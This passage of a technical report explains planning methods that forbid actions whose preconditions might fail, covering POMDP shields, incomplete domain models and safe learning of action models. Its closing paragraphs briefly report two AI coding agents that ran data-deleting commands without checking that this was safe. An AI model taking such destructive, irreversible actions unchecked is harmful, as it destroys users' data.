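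PreCondition Value Iteration (PCVI), the planner written for this purpose, adapts PBVI, which computes values for a sample of belief states and uses them to choose actions at other belief states. At each belief state, PCVI evaluates only the feasible actions. When it looks ahead to a possible list θ, it considers only continuations that begin with an action on that list.

Planning for every possible list can take a lot of computation. With n actions there are up to 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty lists, which is 15 for the coast guard and 511 for a robot with nine actions. Only five of the 15 occur on the coastal map. Chanel and Teichteil-Königsbuch also designed a relaxed version with exponentially lower complexity. According to the thesis, this version plans with the ordinary observations alone, so its policy may not be the best.

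### How much of the gain comes from the list

Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues compared PCVI with PBVI and HSVI2, two standard planners that used penalties, on eight established test problems. They averaged the rewards over 500 simulations. These are the results for five of the problems.

| Problem | PBVI | HSVI2 | PCVI without the list | PCVI with the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.089 | 0.015 | 0.072 | 0.540 |
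| Larger maze | 0.061 | −0.077 | −0.064 | 0.634 |
| Hallway | 0.470 | 0.480 | 0.482 | 0.516 |
| Larger hallway | 0.204 | 0.258 | 0.202 | 0.310 |
| Collecting rock samples | 16.29 | 18.15 | 16.77 | 16.36 |

With the list, PCVI never chose a forbidden action, and it earned more reward than both standard planners in six of the eight problems. It took 0.9 seconds on the small maze, compared with 5.9 for PBVI and 65 for HSVI2. In rock collecting, however, HSVI2 earned more reward and took about one second, while PCVI took over two hours.

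Without the list, PCVI allowed any action that was feasible in at least one possible state and did about as well as PBVI. Most of the improvement in the mazes therefore seems to come from the list, which the standard planners did not receive. Also, the forbidden moves in these mazes were moves into walls, which a real robot could often try without harm.

Comparing the method with equivalent ordinary POMDPs is a better test, because both models then contain the same information. Chanel and Teichteil-Königsbuch made this comparison on robotic test problems and found an advantage in using the special structure of the list. The thesis reports shorter planning times.

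### Who supplies the list

The guarantee depends on information that always correctly identifies the feasible actions. The thesis suggests detecting walls with a circular laser scanner, which it considers precise enough to treat as exact, while camera observations of the goal may be noisy. Many robots also have an execution controller that blocks dangerous commands. If the controller replaces a blocked action with a default one, the original policy may no longer apply and the robot may have to stop and plan again. An AC-POMDP accounts for the controller's restrictions from the start.

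Even a small error rate undermines the guarantee. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be on square 1 or square 3, and its scanner confuses the two 1% of the time. If the scanner reports that south is safe, there is a 1% chance that the robot is on square 1 and would fall if it went south. The AC-POMDP update sets this chance to zero and allows the move.

The robot may also receive a list that contradicts its belief state, for example if it is certain that it is on the path and the list contains only north. The denominator in the update formula is then zero. Ponzoni Carvalho Chanel and colleagues suggest discarding the belief state and starting again, which makes sense only if the list is more reliable than everything else the robot has learned.

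### When a penalty is enough

*Configuration Lattices for Planar Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (Koval, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) proves that, under suitable conditions, a penalty on a robot arm's infeasible movements can work as a ban. The arm pushes an object across a cluttered table and uses touch sensors to locate it. A movement is infeasible if the arm cannot reach the required position or would collide with something.

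In their model, the robot receives −1 for every step in which the object is not in the goal region, and 0 otherwise. An infeasible movement leads to a permanent invalid state in which the robot receives −1 at every step. With a discount factor γ, the total from that point on is

−1 − γ − γ² − … = −1 / (1 − γ)

which is −10 for γ = 0.9. Since no step can yield less than −1, this is the lowest possible total. If the best policy from a belief state is worth more than this, it cannot begin with an infeasible movement, because that would give it exactly the lowest total.

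Koval and colleagues also give two conditions that together ensure the best policy is always worth more. Every position the arm can reach must have at least one feasible movement, and the robot must have some chance of reaching the goal. Making every movement reversible is one way to meet the first condition. The designer does not have to guess a large penalty, because it comes from permanent failure at the lowest reward in the model.

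But the proof also relies on the robot knowing the position of its own arm. It therefore knows whether a movement is feasible, and choosing an infeasible one leads to the invalid state with certainty. The coast guard does not have this knowledge. Suppose that with the same rewards it can choose between a single move with a 5% chance of a fall and a safe detour of three moves, both of which otherwise reach the goal. The two options are worth

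Risky move: −1 + 0.05 × (−0.9 / 0.1) = −1.45

Safe detour: −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71

The best policy takes the risk, and would do so whenever the chance of a fall is below 19%. The theorem therefore shows that a penalty can rule out actions the robot knows are infeasible, but not actions that only might be infeasible.

Discounting makes the risk acceptable here because it keeps the loss from permanent failure finite. Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues (2014) point out in *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* that, without discounting, the expected cost is infinite whenever every step before the goal has a positive cost and there is any chance of never reaching it. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a fall would then be worse than any detour that is certain to reach the goal at a finite expected cost.

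Chatterjee and colleagues call an action *allowed* if, whatever the robot observes next, it can still reach the goal with probability 1. They prove that a policy with any chance of choosing a disallowed action cannot reach the goal with probability 1. Under the fatal reading, which one of their constructions uses, an action that might be unavailable is never allowed, so the all-states rule follows from minimising expected cost. In some of their problems, however, guaranteeing the goal takes an expected number of steps that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the model.

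### The rule inside a probabilistic planner

Blumenthal and Shani keep the all-states rule and use probabilities only to choose among the actions it permits. Their planner is a version of POMCP, which usually represents its belief state with a random sample of states. Such a sample can miss a state where an action's precondition fails. If there is a 0.1% chance that the robot is on square 1, a sample of 1,000 states misses that square about 37% of the time, and the planner might treat going south as safe.

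Blumenthal and Shani avoid this by storing the initial belief state and the history of actions and observations. To check a precondition, the planner works backwards through the history and calculates what must have been true at the start. For example, suppose the robot has moved east twice and the planner is considering a move south to square a, which requires the robot to be on square 3. The robot must then have been on square 2 one move earlier and on square 1 at the start. If it might also have started on square 2 or 3, the precondition is not guaranteed, so the planner leaves the action out of its search tree. A logic solver does the same check for more complicated conditions.

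The model does not directly include noisy sensors, but it can represent one as an exact reading of an unreliable indicator. For example, the robot sees for certain that a green light is on, but the light only sometimes matches the presence of a wall. Seeing the light does not make the wall certain, so the rule still forbids any action that requires a wall.

### Shields with a threshold

Recent work on forbidding actions often uses a *shield*, a component that restricts which actions an agent may choose while it learns or acts. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes shields that keep an agent within a *winning region*, a set of belief states from which some policy avoids unsafe states with certainty and reaches the goal with probability 1. The shield permits an action only if every belief state that might follow is in the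 region.

This is stricter than checking only the next action, because it also excludes actions that are safe now but lead to a situation with no safe way to the goal. Sets of possible states are enough to find the region, as in conformant planning, but a model with only 20 states has more than a million such sets.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) finds that shields based only on possible states can be too conservative to use. One test case is an aircraft that taxis along a runway and estimates its position with a camera and a neural network. The network sometimes misjudges the position. A shield that did not account for how likely these errors were could not guarantee safety from any set of possible states.

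Their own shield starts from a list of permitted actions for each state. It estimates the network's error rates from labelled images and gives each rate a range instead of a single value, because the data are limited. Different values within these ranges lead to different belief states after the same observations. The shield allows an action if

Pr(the action is permitted in the true state) ≥ β

for every belief state consistent with the observations and the ranges. On the coastal path, suppose a robot is on square 3 or square 1, and the chance that it is on square 1 is somewhere between 1% and 4%. Going south is then safe with a probability of at least 96%. The shield allows it if β is 0.95 and forbids it if β is 0.99.

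If β is 1, the shield applies the all-states rule. Test data alone cannot show that a sensor makes no errors. If a network classifies all 300 test images correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is still about 1%. A designer who relies on such a network must either accept a β below 1 or find actions that are safe despite its errors.

In four test cases, Scarbro and Mangal's shield and its variants were safer than existing methods. The version with a proven guarantee calculates a set large enough to contain every consistent belief state, which takes too long for the largest models. A faster version checks only a sample of these belief states and can handle larger models, but it may miss one in which the action is too dangerous.

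## The gripper with a possible defect, and preconditions the planner is unsure of

The coast guard robot knew which moves were safe on each square but not which square it was on. A planner can also know the state of the world but be unsure what its actions require. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2013) gives the example of a robot that carries balls between rooms with a gripper. The modeller suspects that the gripper has an internal defect, but nobody can confirm this until the robot carries out the plan. A defective gripper can pick up only light balls, while a sound one can also pick up heavy balls.

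The modeller expresses this doubt by marking "the ball is light" as a *possible precondition* of picking up a ball, a condition that the action may or may not need. The modeller also doesn't know whether anyone has cleaned the gripper, so "the ball becomes dirty" is a *possible effect* of the same action.

### Robustness as a total probability

Each possible precondition or effect is either real or not, so K of them define 2ᴷ complete models, exactly one of which is true. The gripper has two, which makes four models. The modeller can give each a weight, the probability that it is real, and the default is 1/2. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the possible preconditions and effects are independent, so the probability of a complete model is a product of these weights and their complements. The *robustness* of a plan π is

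R(π) = Σ Pr(D), over all complete models D in which π reaches the goal

Suppose a robot has two grippers, A and B, and must pick up one heavy ball. Each gripper is defective with probability 0.3, independently of the other. The last three columns of the table show whether a plan works in each of the four models.

| Gripper A | Gripper B | Probability | Use A only | A then B, if a failed action is skipped | A then B, if a failed action ends the plan |
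|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 0.49 | Works | Works | Works |
| Sound | Defective | 0.21 | Works | Works | Fails |
| Defective | Sound | 0.21 | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Defective | Defective | 0.09 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Robustness | | | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.49 |

If the robot skips failed actions, the second gripper raises the robustness from 0.7 to 0.91. If any failed action ends the plan, the second gripper gains nothing, because the plan is over before B can make up for a defect in A. A robot that stopped as soon as it held the ball would still succeed with probability 0.7. But a fixed sequence includes the attempt with B even when A already has the ball, and that attempt may fail too, which lowers the robustness to 0.49. (This assumes that B may grasp a ball that A is holding. If picking up a ball requires it to be on the floor, one of the two attempts always fails and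 the robustness is 0.)

*Planning with Incomplete User Preferences and Domain Models* (Nguyen, 2014) defines both rules formally. *Generous execution* is the no-effect reading, and *STRIPS execution* is the fatal reading, in which a failed action leads to a dead-end state. A plan can therefore never be more robust under STRIPS execution than under generous execution.

Trying the same gripper again does not help under either rule. In Nguyen's definitions, all uses of one general action description share the same real preconditions within a complete model. The modeller must therefore describe picking up with A and picking up with B as separate kinds of action. If both used the same description, the grippers would be both sound or both defective, and the plan with two grippers would have a robustness of at most 0.7.

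Nguyen and colleagues prefer generous execution because they expect failures when the model is incomplete, and a planner can add backup actions only if a failure doesn't end the plan. That is a good reason to want failures to be harmless, but some may still do harm. If a defective gripper drops the ball on the other gripper, the figure of 0.91 is wrong.

### Turning doubts about actions into doubts about the state

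Nguyen and colleagues translate the problem into conformant probabilistic planning, the search for a fixed sequence of actions that is likely enough to reach the goal. The translation has three steps:

1. For each possible precondition or effect, add a hidden fact to the state that records whether it is real. No action changes these facts.
2. Create an initial belief state with one state for each complete model. With two grippers, its four states have the probabilities in the table.
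3. Remove the preconditions from every action and make them conditions on its effects. Picking up with A now puts the ball in the gripper if A is sound or the ball is light, and otherwise does nothing.

They prove that a plan has a robustness of at least ρ exactly when its translation reaches the goal with a probability of at least ρ. An existing planner such as Probabilistic-FF can therefore do the search. Such a planner requires preconditions to be guaranteed, but this excludes no plans here because the third step removed all the preconditions, as in the recoded bomb problem.

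The translation can become large, because an action needs a separate conditional effect for every combination of its possible preconditions and effects. STRIPS execution needs further effects that lead to the dead end. Nguyen and Kambhampati (2014) prove in *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models* that even calculating the robustness of a given plan is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

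### More robots, longer plans

Nguyen and colleagues tested the translation on a delivery problem with two cities. Each city has three heavy containers that have to go to the other city, and robots must load them onto a truck. The robots come from up to five manufacturers, and each city has one robot from each. With probability 0.7, a manufacturer's robots cannot load heavy containers. This applies to both of its robots or to neither, while different manufacturers are independent. Failed actions are skipped, so a plan that tries robots from k manufacturers in both cities has a robustness of

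1 − 0.7ᵏ

The experiment used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives the highest threshold for which the planner found a plan.

| Manufacturers | Best possible robustness | Highest threshold met | Steps in the plan | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 32 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 42 | 42 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.6 | 50 | 108 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.7 | 58 | 253 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 66 | 551 |

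The planner met every threshold that the formula allows, and proved that no plan existed in the other cases. But some of its plans were longer than necessary. With five manufacturers and a threshold of 0.4, it returned a 66-step plan that used robots from all five, although two manufacturers and 42 steps would have been enough. A threshold of 0.9 would require seven manufacturers, and no number of them would give a robustness of 1.

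In a second test, satellites had to take pictures with lenses that might be faulty. With five lens materials and a robustness threshold of 0.7, the planner found no plan in 15 minutes, although the problem had only 2⁵ = 32 complete models and a plan with a robustness of 0.7075 existed.

### DeFault and the causes of failure

*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) presents DeFault, a planner that labels every action and fact as it builds a plan, instead of translating the problem. Each label lists the combinations of possible preconditions and effects that would make the plan fail at that point. Such a combination is called a *diagnosis*. The plan to use gripper A has one diagnosis, a defect in A.

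DeFault treats a failed action as the end of the plan, so the plan to use A and then B has two diagnoses, a defect in A and a defect in B. It therefore looks worse than using A alone, as in the last column of the table. If the robot skipped failed actions, the plan would have a single diagnosis, both defects together, and would look better.

Counting diagnoses is easier than counting all the models in which a plan fails, but less accurate. With weights of 1/2, a single defect that ruins a plan does so in half of all models, while a pair that must occur together does so in a quarter. DeFault therefore compares plans by their number of single-cause diagnoses first, and uses larger combinations only to break ties.

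Weber and Bryce tested several versions of DeFault on four kinds of problem with up to ten thousand possible preconditions and effects. In one, an agent crosses a grid to collect treasure and may need a bridge between some squares. In another, a modular printer accepts only certain paper sizes, and its documentation does not list them all. For comparison, one version of the planner ignored the uncertainty and assumed the best case.

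In 629 cases, the version that counted only single-cause diagnoses found a plan that worked in more models than the optimistic planner's plan did, and in 155 cases its plan worked in fewer. But the optimistic planner solved 1,751 problems, while the most successful careful version solved 1,081. POND, a conformant probabilistic planner given translated versions of the problems, solved only 232.

Weber and Bryce also built an agent, Goalie, that carries out DeFault's plans and plans again when one fails. While acting, Goalie assumes that a failed action leaves the state unchanged, although DeFault assumes during planning that a failed action ends the plan. This makes sense if the agent can observe the result. DeFault would plan to use gripper A, with a robustness of 0.7. If the ball stayed on the floor, a robot that planned again could try gripper B, so its chance of success would still be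 0.91. In the tests, careful plans failed less often and needed less replanning, and they led to fewer actions on problems that needed around 100 steps. On the slower problems, however, the optimistic planner was often faster overall, sometimes by a factor of ten.

Nguyen's later planner, PISA, adopts DeFault's rule for failed actions because the rule makes robustness much easier to estimate, although Nguyen and colleagues had criticised it as less useful in practice. DeFault uses its failure labels mainly to choose between plans that look equally short, whereas PISA uses estimates of robustness to guide the whole search. In five kinds of problem, PISA found a more robust plan than DeFault in 46% to 61% of cases. Where the two planners' best plans were equally robust, PISA was faster in at least three quarters of cases.

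### Treating every possible precondition as real

To apply the all-states rule, the planner includes every complete model in its belief state. The rule then allows an action only if all its preconditions hold, including the possible ones. Neither gripper may touch the heavy ball, so the rule removes both the plan with a robustness of 0.91 and the one with 0.7. In the delivery problem, no robot may load a container, however many manufacturers there are. The rule still allows the robot to carry light balls, or to lift the heavy one after a test shows that the gripper is sound.

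An action's possible effects can also mean that the preconditions of later actions are no longer guaranteed. Robertson (2012), in *Planning in Incomplete Domains*, describes a printer component that may jam when it takes a sheet of A4 paper. The component must be clear to take a sheet, so the rule allows the first sheet but forbids the second, because the first may have caused a jam. Robertson concludes that plans made for the worst case in this way are correct but "likely to be few or nonexistent".

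The rule is at least easy to apply. When the initial state is known and no action or goal requires a fact to be false, the planner need only consider the most pessimistic model, in which every possible precondition is real, every possible harmful effect occurs and no possible helpful effect does. If a plan works in this model, every fact that is true at a given step is also true at that step in all the other models, so the plan works in them too. An ordinary planner can therefore find a guaranteed plan without counting any models.

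The same argument shows that if such a problem has a guaranteed plan, it has one that satisfies the rule, even when failed actions are harmless. Suppose a plan reaches the goal in every model when the robot skips failed actions. It then works in the most pessimistic model, and deleting the actions that fail there leaves a plan that satisfies the rule. The rule does exclude plans that are likely, but not certain, to work.

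This depends on the doubts being independent. If the modeller knew that exactly one of the two grippers was defective, trying A and then B would certainly succeed under generous execution, but the rule would forbid both attempts. No single model would then be the most pessimistic, just as neither bomb location was worse than the other in the recoded bomb problem.

*Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) describes a compromise. Its planner uses a similar translation and first looks for a plan with a success probability of 1. If it finds none, it lowers the required probability in small steps until it finds a plan. It therefore accepts risk only when it finds no guaranteed plan, but it sets no limit on that risk.

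Whether the rule is worth its cost depends on what a failure would do and what the alternatives are. Nguyen suggests adding a penalty M for a failed plan, so that a plan with cost V and robustness R has an expected cost of

R × V + (1 − R) × M

Suppose using the grippers costs 5, and calling a person to carry the ball costs 20 but is certain to work. If a failed lift only leaves the ball on the floor and M is 25, trying both grippers has an expected cost of 0.91 × 5 + 0.09 × 25 = 6.8. The rule would require calling the person, at nearly three times that cost. If a failed lift drops the ball and ends the plan, the grippers give a robustness of at most 0.7. Calling the person is then better whenever M is above 55, which it would be if the ball could injure someone's foot.

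The case for the rule is also stronger when the weights are guesses, as it was when nobody knew how well the dryer worked. The default weight of 1/2 reflects only a lack of information.

However, strict use of the rule can make a doubt permanent. One successful lift of a heavy ball would show that the gripper is sound, and the rule would then allow every later lift. But the rule forbids that first lift while the gripper is in doubt, so without a separate test the planner cannot find out. Weber and Bryce let Goalie try doubtful actions because it has no other way to learn about them.

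Neither robustness nor the all-states rule accounts for a precondition that nobody suspected. Nguyen and colleagues assume that a condition missing from the modeller's lists does not affect the action. If the gripper also fails on wet balls and the modeller never considered this, a plan to pick up a light, wet ball has a robustness of 1 and satisfies the rule, but fails every time.

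## The delivery truck, and preconditions learned from past successes

For the gripper, a modeller could at least list the conditions that picking up a ball might require. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers a planner that has no description of the actions, only records of successful runs, perhaps by a human operator. Each record gives the complete state before and after every action. The planner must use these records to solve a new problem without trying anything that could fail. One example in the paper is a team of tiny robots delivering drugs inside a patient's body. The robots probably couldn't make a new plan if the first one failed.

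Their solution is to suspect every fact. If a fact held each time someone used an action, the planner treats it as a precondition of that action. If the action ever worked without it, the fact can't be a precondition and the planner drops it. Write a state as a set of facts, with s before a recorded use of action a and s′ after it:

learned preconditions of a = the facts in every recorded s

learned effects of a = the facts that are in s′ but not in s, for at least one recorded use

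An ordinary planner can then use this conservative model. As in the gripper example, this applies the all-states rule to models, in this case to every model that fits the records.

### Two runs of a truck

Stern and Juba illustrate the method with a truck, a package and three locations, A, B and C. The truck is at one of the locations, and the package is at one of them or on the truck, so there are 12 states. There are 12 actions: six drives from one location to another, and a pickup and an unloading at each location.

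In the first run, the package is at B. The truck drives from A to B, picks up the package, drives to C and unloads it. Suppose that in a second run the truck drives from A to B to C while the package stays at A.

| Action | Learned preconditions after the first run | After both runs |
|---|---|---|
| Drive from A to B | Truck at A, package at B | Truck at A |
| Pick up at B | Truck at B, package at B | Truck at B, package at B |
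| Drive from B to C | Truck at B, package on the truck | Truck at B |
| Unload at C | Truck at C, package on the truck | Truck at C, package on the truck |

After the first run, the model allows driving from A to B only when the package is at B. A person knows this requirement is false, but it is consistent with the first run. The second run removes it because the truck made the same drive then with the package at A.

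In reality, 30 combinations of a state and an action work. The model permits four of them after the first run and ten after both. The other 20 all involve the eight actions not yet used, so the truck can reach C but cannot leave.

### Why every plan is safe

Stern and Juba call a learned model *safe* if, whenever it permits an action, the action is applicable in reality and leads to the state the model predicts.

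A real precondition must have held every time the action succeeded, so it is among the learned preconditions. If all the learned preconditions hold, all the real ones do too, and the action is applicable.

Any fact that changed during a recorded use of an action must be an effect of that action, so every learned effect is real. The model may still lack a real effect if the fact was already true before every recorded use. Suppose that driving also locks the truck's doors, and that the doors were already locked before every recorded drive. The records contain no change, so the model doesn't include locking as an effect. But it does include locked doors as a precondition, so it permits driving only when the doors are already locked and the missing effect would change nothing.

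The model and reality therefore agree after the first action of a plan and, by the same argument, after every later action. So a plan that reaches the goal in the model also reaches it in reality.

This guarantee can cover preconditions that nobody suspected. If the records include whether each ball was wet, and every successful pickup involved a dry ball, the learned model requires a dry ball. The model can't learn this requirement if the records leave out wetness. The proof also assumes that the records contain no errors, that actions have predictable results and no conditional effects, and that an action works whenever a fixed list of facts holds.

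### Solvable problems without a plan

The planner may fail to find a plan when one exists. Without any records, it has no actions at all. After the two truck runs, it can't fetch a package from A, because nobody has picked one up there.

Juba, Le and Stern (2021) prove in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* that no safe method using the same records can permit an action in a state where the conservative model forbids it. In such a state, at least one learned precondition is false, although it was true at every recorded use of the action. The records are consistent with it being a real precondition, so the action could fail.

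The planner's own successes do not remove suspected preconditions either, because, as with the gripper, it never tries an action while one is unmet. After the first truck run, it could send the truck from A to B a thousand times with the package at B and would still forbid the drive with the package at C. Only a run by someone less cautious can remove the requirement that the package be at B.

### How many runs are enough

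Stern and Juba prove that the planner will probably be able to solve most new problems if the number of recorded runs, m, satisfies

m ≥ (2 ln d) (|A| / ε) (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of variables that describe a state, and d is the largest number of values any variable can take. The share of solvable problems that the planner may fail to solve is ε, and δ is the probability that unrepresentative records cause it to fail on a larger share.

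The truck example has 12 actions and two variables, the locations of the truck and the package. The package has four possible locations, so d is 4. With ε and δ both at 5%, the bound is

2 ln 4 × 240 × (2 + log₂ 480) ≈ 2.773 × 240 × 10.907 ≈ 7,258 runs

That is a lot of deliveries for a world with 12 states, since one well-chosen run of 18 actions would be enough to learn the whole model. The truck could drive every route in both directions with the package waiting at A, then do the same with the package on board, picking it up and unloading it once at each location.

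The bound is so much higher because it holds for any mix of problems and any way of producing the runs. The proof considers two ways the planner can fail. First, the planner may never have seen an action it needs. It can ignore actions that appear in fewer than one run in 480, because together they affect at most 2.5% of problems, but it must have seen all the others. Second, false preconditions may remain. For the truck, there are 4²⁴ possible sets of learned preconditions, about 280 trillion. The proof adds up the probabilities that each harmful set survives all the runs, although a few varied runs would eliminate most of these sets at once.

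The bound also assumes that new problems come from the same source as the recorded ones. If the recorded drivers hardly ever went from C to B, the planner may be unable to make that trip, but under this assumption new problems will hardly ever require it. Safety doesn't depend on the assumption. On an unfamiliar kind of problem, the planner may find no plan, but any plan it does find will work.

A failure to find a plan can be hard to interpret. Suppose 90% of new problems are solvable and the planner misses 5% of those. It then finds no plan for 14.5% of problems, which are the 10% that are unsolvable and the 4.5% that are solvable but missed. So when it finds no plan, there is a 31% chance that one exists. To reduce this chance to 5%, ε would have to be about 0.6%, which raises the bound to about 62,000 runs.

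### One description for every drive

The bound is also high because the method treats each drive as a separate action. With 100 locations, there would be 9,900 drives, 100 pickups and 100 unloadings, and the bound would be about 38 million runs.

Juba and colleagues instead learn general actions, such as driving a truck from one location to another. They assume that an action's preconditions and effects involve only the objects named in the action. A single drive from A to B is then enough to learn how to drive between any two locations. The package's location can't become a false precondition, because the package isn't named in the driving action.

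The paper's bound for the truck example is 324 runs with ε and δ at 5%, however many locations there are. That figure covers only the truck's location and whether the package is on the truck. Counting the package's location as a separate kind of fact raises the figure to 412.

The assumption about named objects can be wrong. If a drive depends on a bridge that the action doesn't name, a model learned while the bridge was open would still permit the drive after the bridge closed.

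In experiments, the method needed far fewer runs than the bound. Juba and colleagues tested it on 12 domains from the International Planning Competition, adding recorded actions one at a time until the learned model matched the real one. One run was enough in 11 domains, and the twelfth, a parking problem, took two. The method never needed more recorded actions than FAMA, an earlier learner without a safety guarantee. On one floor-tile problem, it needed 16 and FAMA needed 52.

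These runs were solutions to whole problems, and most used each action in several different situations. The researchers also knew when to stop because they had the real model for comparison. Someone who has only the records can't tell whether a remaining precondition is real or just reflects a habit of the people who produced the records.

### Conditional effects and numbers

Conditional effects are much harder to learn than preconditions. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. If the records contain a reaction with two possible causes, the paper's method, Conditional-SAM, permits the medicine only where it can predict the result, which is when neither possible cause is present, when both are, or when the patient already has the reaction.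 If both causes are present, the model predicts a reaction, so a planner whose goal excludes one will not use the medicine.

The number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of facts in a condition. With 20 facts, 12 actions, and ε and δ both at 5%, the bound is about 730,000 runs if each condition involves at most one fact, and about 20 million if it may involve two. Mordoch and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable for any method that guarantees safety. Turning a precondition into a condition on the effects, the remedy for the recoded bomb problem, therefore makes an action harder to learn from records.

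In tests on six domains, planners using the learned models solved every new problem in three domains and none in a fourth. In the other two, they solved 25% and 16% of the problems. The learned preconditions in those two were almost equivalent to the real ones, but the planners ran out of time or memory, probably because the learned formulas were so complicated.

*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to quantities such as weight and fuel. If a truck has driven safely with loads of 2 and 5 tonnes, the paper's method, N-SAM, also permits 3 tonnes but not 6. With several quantities, it permits any combination inside the smallest convex region that contains all the successful cases. This is safe if the real limits are linear inequalities, because any weighted average of successful cases then satisfies them too.

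With n quantities, N-SAM permits an action only after at least n + 1 suitably different successes. An improved version, N-SAM\*, permits an action after one success, but at first only when the quantities have the same values as in that success. N-SAM\* requires no more data than any other safe method.

For some simple numeric conditions, such as a load limit that depends on the fuel, no number of runs can guarantee that a safe model will solve most new problems. Suppose the successful drives, plotted by load and fuel, all lie on a circle. A straight line can separate any other point on the circle from the recorded ones. That line could be the real limit, so a safe model has to exclude the new point, however many points the records contain. Fixed upper and lower limits on each separate quantity do not have this problem.

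### Hidden facts and random outcomes

The methods so far assume that the records contain every fact. Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, point out that if one fact is always hidden, any action might require it to be true or to be false, so a safe model could never permit any action.

They therefore assume that whenever an action succeeds without some fact that it doesn't need, this fact is visible both before and after the action with probability at least η. The bound on the number of runs then grows in proportion to 1/η. In one test, each fact was visible at random, independently before and after each action. For the puzzle game Sokoban, learning the preconditions took 6 recorded actions with full visibility, 55 when each fact was visible 30% of the time, and 563 at 10%.

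A second method from the same paper, EPI-SAM, uses conformant planning to learn more from incomplete records. Suppose a fact was false before two consecutive actions and true after both, but wasn't observed in between. At least one of the actions must have made it true. EPI-SAM represents each possible explanation as a possible initial state and looks for a plan that works for all of them. Such a plan might use both actions in the same order, so that the fact becomes true whichever action was responsible.

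Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, consider actions with random outcomes. They aim to learn a model with which a planner can reach the goal about as often as the policies that produced the records. Earlier work assumed that each fact changes independently, but Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, deal with outcomes that change several facts together, as when a package falls off the truck and breaks. Their model permits an action only in states where the model's predictions are accurate. A plan may still fail by chance, but the planner can take that risk into account.

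### A model that misses no plan

A planner may find no plan in the conservative model either because it needs more records or because no plan works. To help distinguish these cases, *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) pairs this model with an optimistic one. The conservative model permits a step only if every model that fits the records permits it. It is therefore *sound*, meaning that all its plans work. The optimistic model permits a step if at least one of those models does, which makes it *complete*. It includes every plan that works, along with many that don't.

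If the sound model has a plan, the agent can carry it out. If even the complete model has no plan, the problem is unsolvable. If only the complete model has a plan, the records don't determine whether the problem is solvable. After the first truck run, the third case applies to a truck at A that has to drive to B while the package is at C.

The complete model can take a long time to become useful. Eight of the truck's 12 actions do not appear in either run, so based on the records, each could have any effect. The complete model therefore can't rule out any goal yet.

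Aineto and Scala also learn from failures. Suppose the package is at B and the truck is at A, and an attempt to pick up the package at B fails. Only the truck's location can explain the failure, so the truck being at B must be a precondition. If the package had been at C instead, either its location or the truck's could have caused the failure. A failure can therefore make the complete model stricter, but it never makes the sound model more permissive, because it can only show that some precondition is real.

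With enough varied records, the two models become the same, which shows that the learner has found the real one. If no model fits the records, either the records contain errors or the method's assumptions are wrong. This is a useful warning because the safety proof depends on those assumptions.

In tests on four domains, Aineto and Scala scored each model on how well it distinguished steps that work from steps that don't. The complete model usually did better at first and the sound model later, but neither was better throughout.

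### Learning by trying

A learner that may experiment can remove a false precondition itself. Stern and Juba contrast their method with that of Walsh and Littman (2008), whose learner tries actions under optimistic assumptions about them and corrects its model after failures. Walsh and Littman prove a limit on how many attempts can fail before the model is good enough.

Suppose the records contain one use of an action in a world with 20 yes-or-no facts. All 20 are suspected preconditions. If two are real and the learner can change one fact at a time, it can test them all in 20 attempts. Two attempts fail, and the other 18 succeed, each removing a false precondition.

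Choosing tests carefully can reduce their number but can't make them safe. A test provides new information only if the models that fit the records disagree about its result, and in that case at least one of them predicts that the action will fail. In Stern and Juba's setting, the all-states rule therefore forbids every informative test. Aineto and Scala suggest testing exactly these cases, where the sound and complete models differ, to learn faster.

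*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) presents OHCAM, a learner that chooses which actions to try based on which parts of its action model are still uncertain. It learns conditional effects, including effects on every object of a certain kind, from a limited number of interactions. It also tolerates noisy observations, while Conditional-SAM requires error-free records, possibly a huge number of them. But the agent has to try actions before it can predict their results.

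*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a learner that uses images instead of lists of facts, which makes ordinary camera recordings usable. The learner has to estimate which facts hold in each image and what each action does at the same time, and it expresses both as probabilities. However, a high probability that a fact is not a precondition is weaker evidence than a recorded success without that fact, so a plan that relies on such an estimate may be reckless.

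Experiments make the most sense under the no-effect reading, where a failed attempt only wastes time. But records of successful runs don't show what happens when an action fails, so a learner that has only these records can't tell whether a truck that sets off in the wrong circumstances will stay where it is or end up in a river.

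## AI coding agents that destroyed data after an unchecked assumption

The delivery truck's planner had only records of successes, but coding agents, in which a language model chooses commands and runs them on a computer, fail constantly. In a Hacker News discussion copied on the site frontpage, one commenter describes their usual way of working as a loop in which the model writes code that calls a function that doesn't exist, the code crashes, and the model reads the error message and tries again. This works because a crash in a test run does no damage. The no-effect reading is accurate for much of what a coding agent does.

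In July 2025 and April 2026, two AI coding agents reportedly ran commands that delete or overwrite data without checking a condition that had to hold for the commands to be safe. The published accounts do not discuss planning theory, so the analysis of both incidents in terms of the all-states rule is this report's own.

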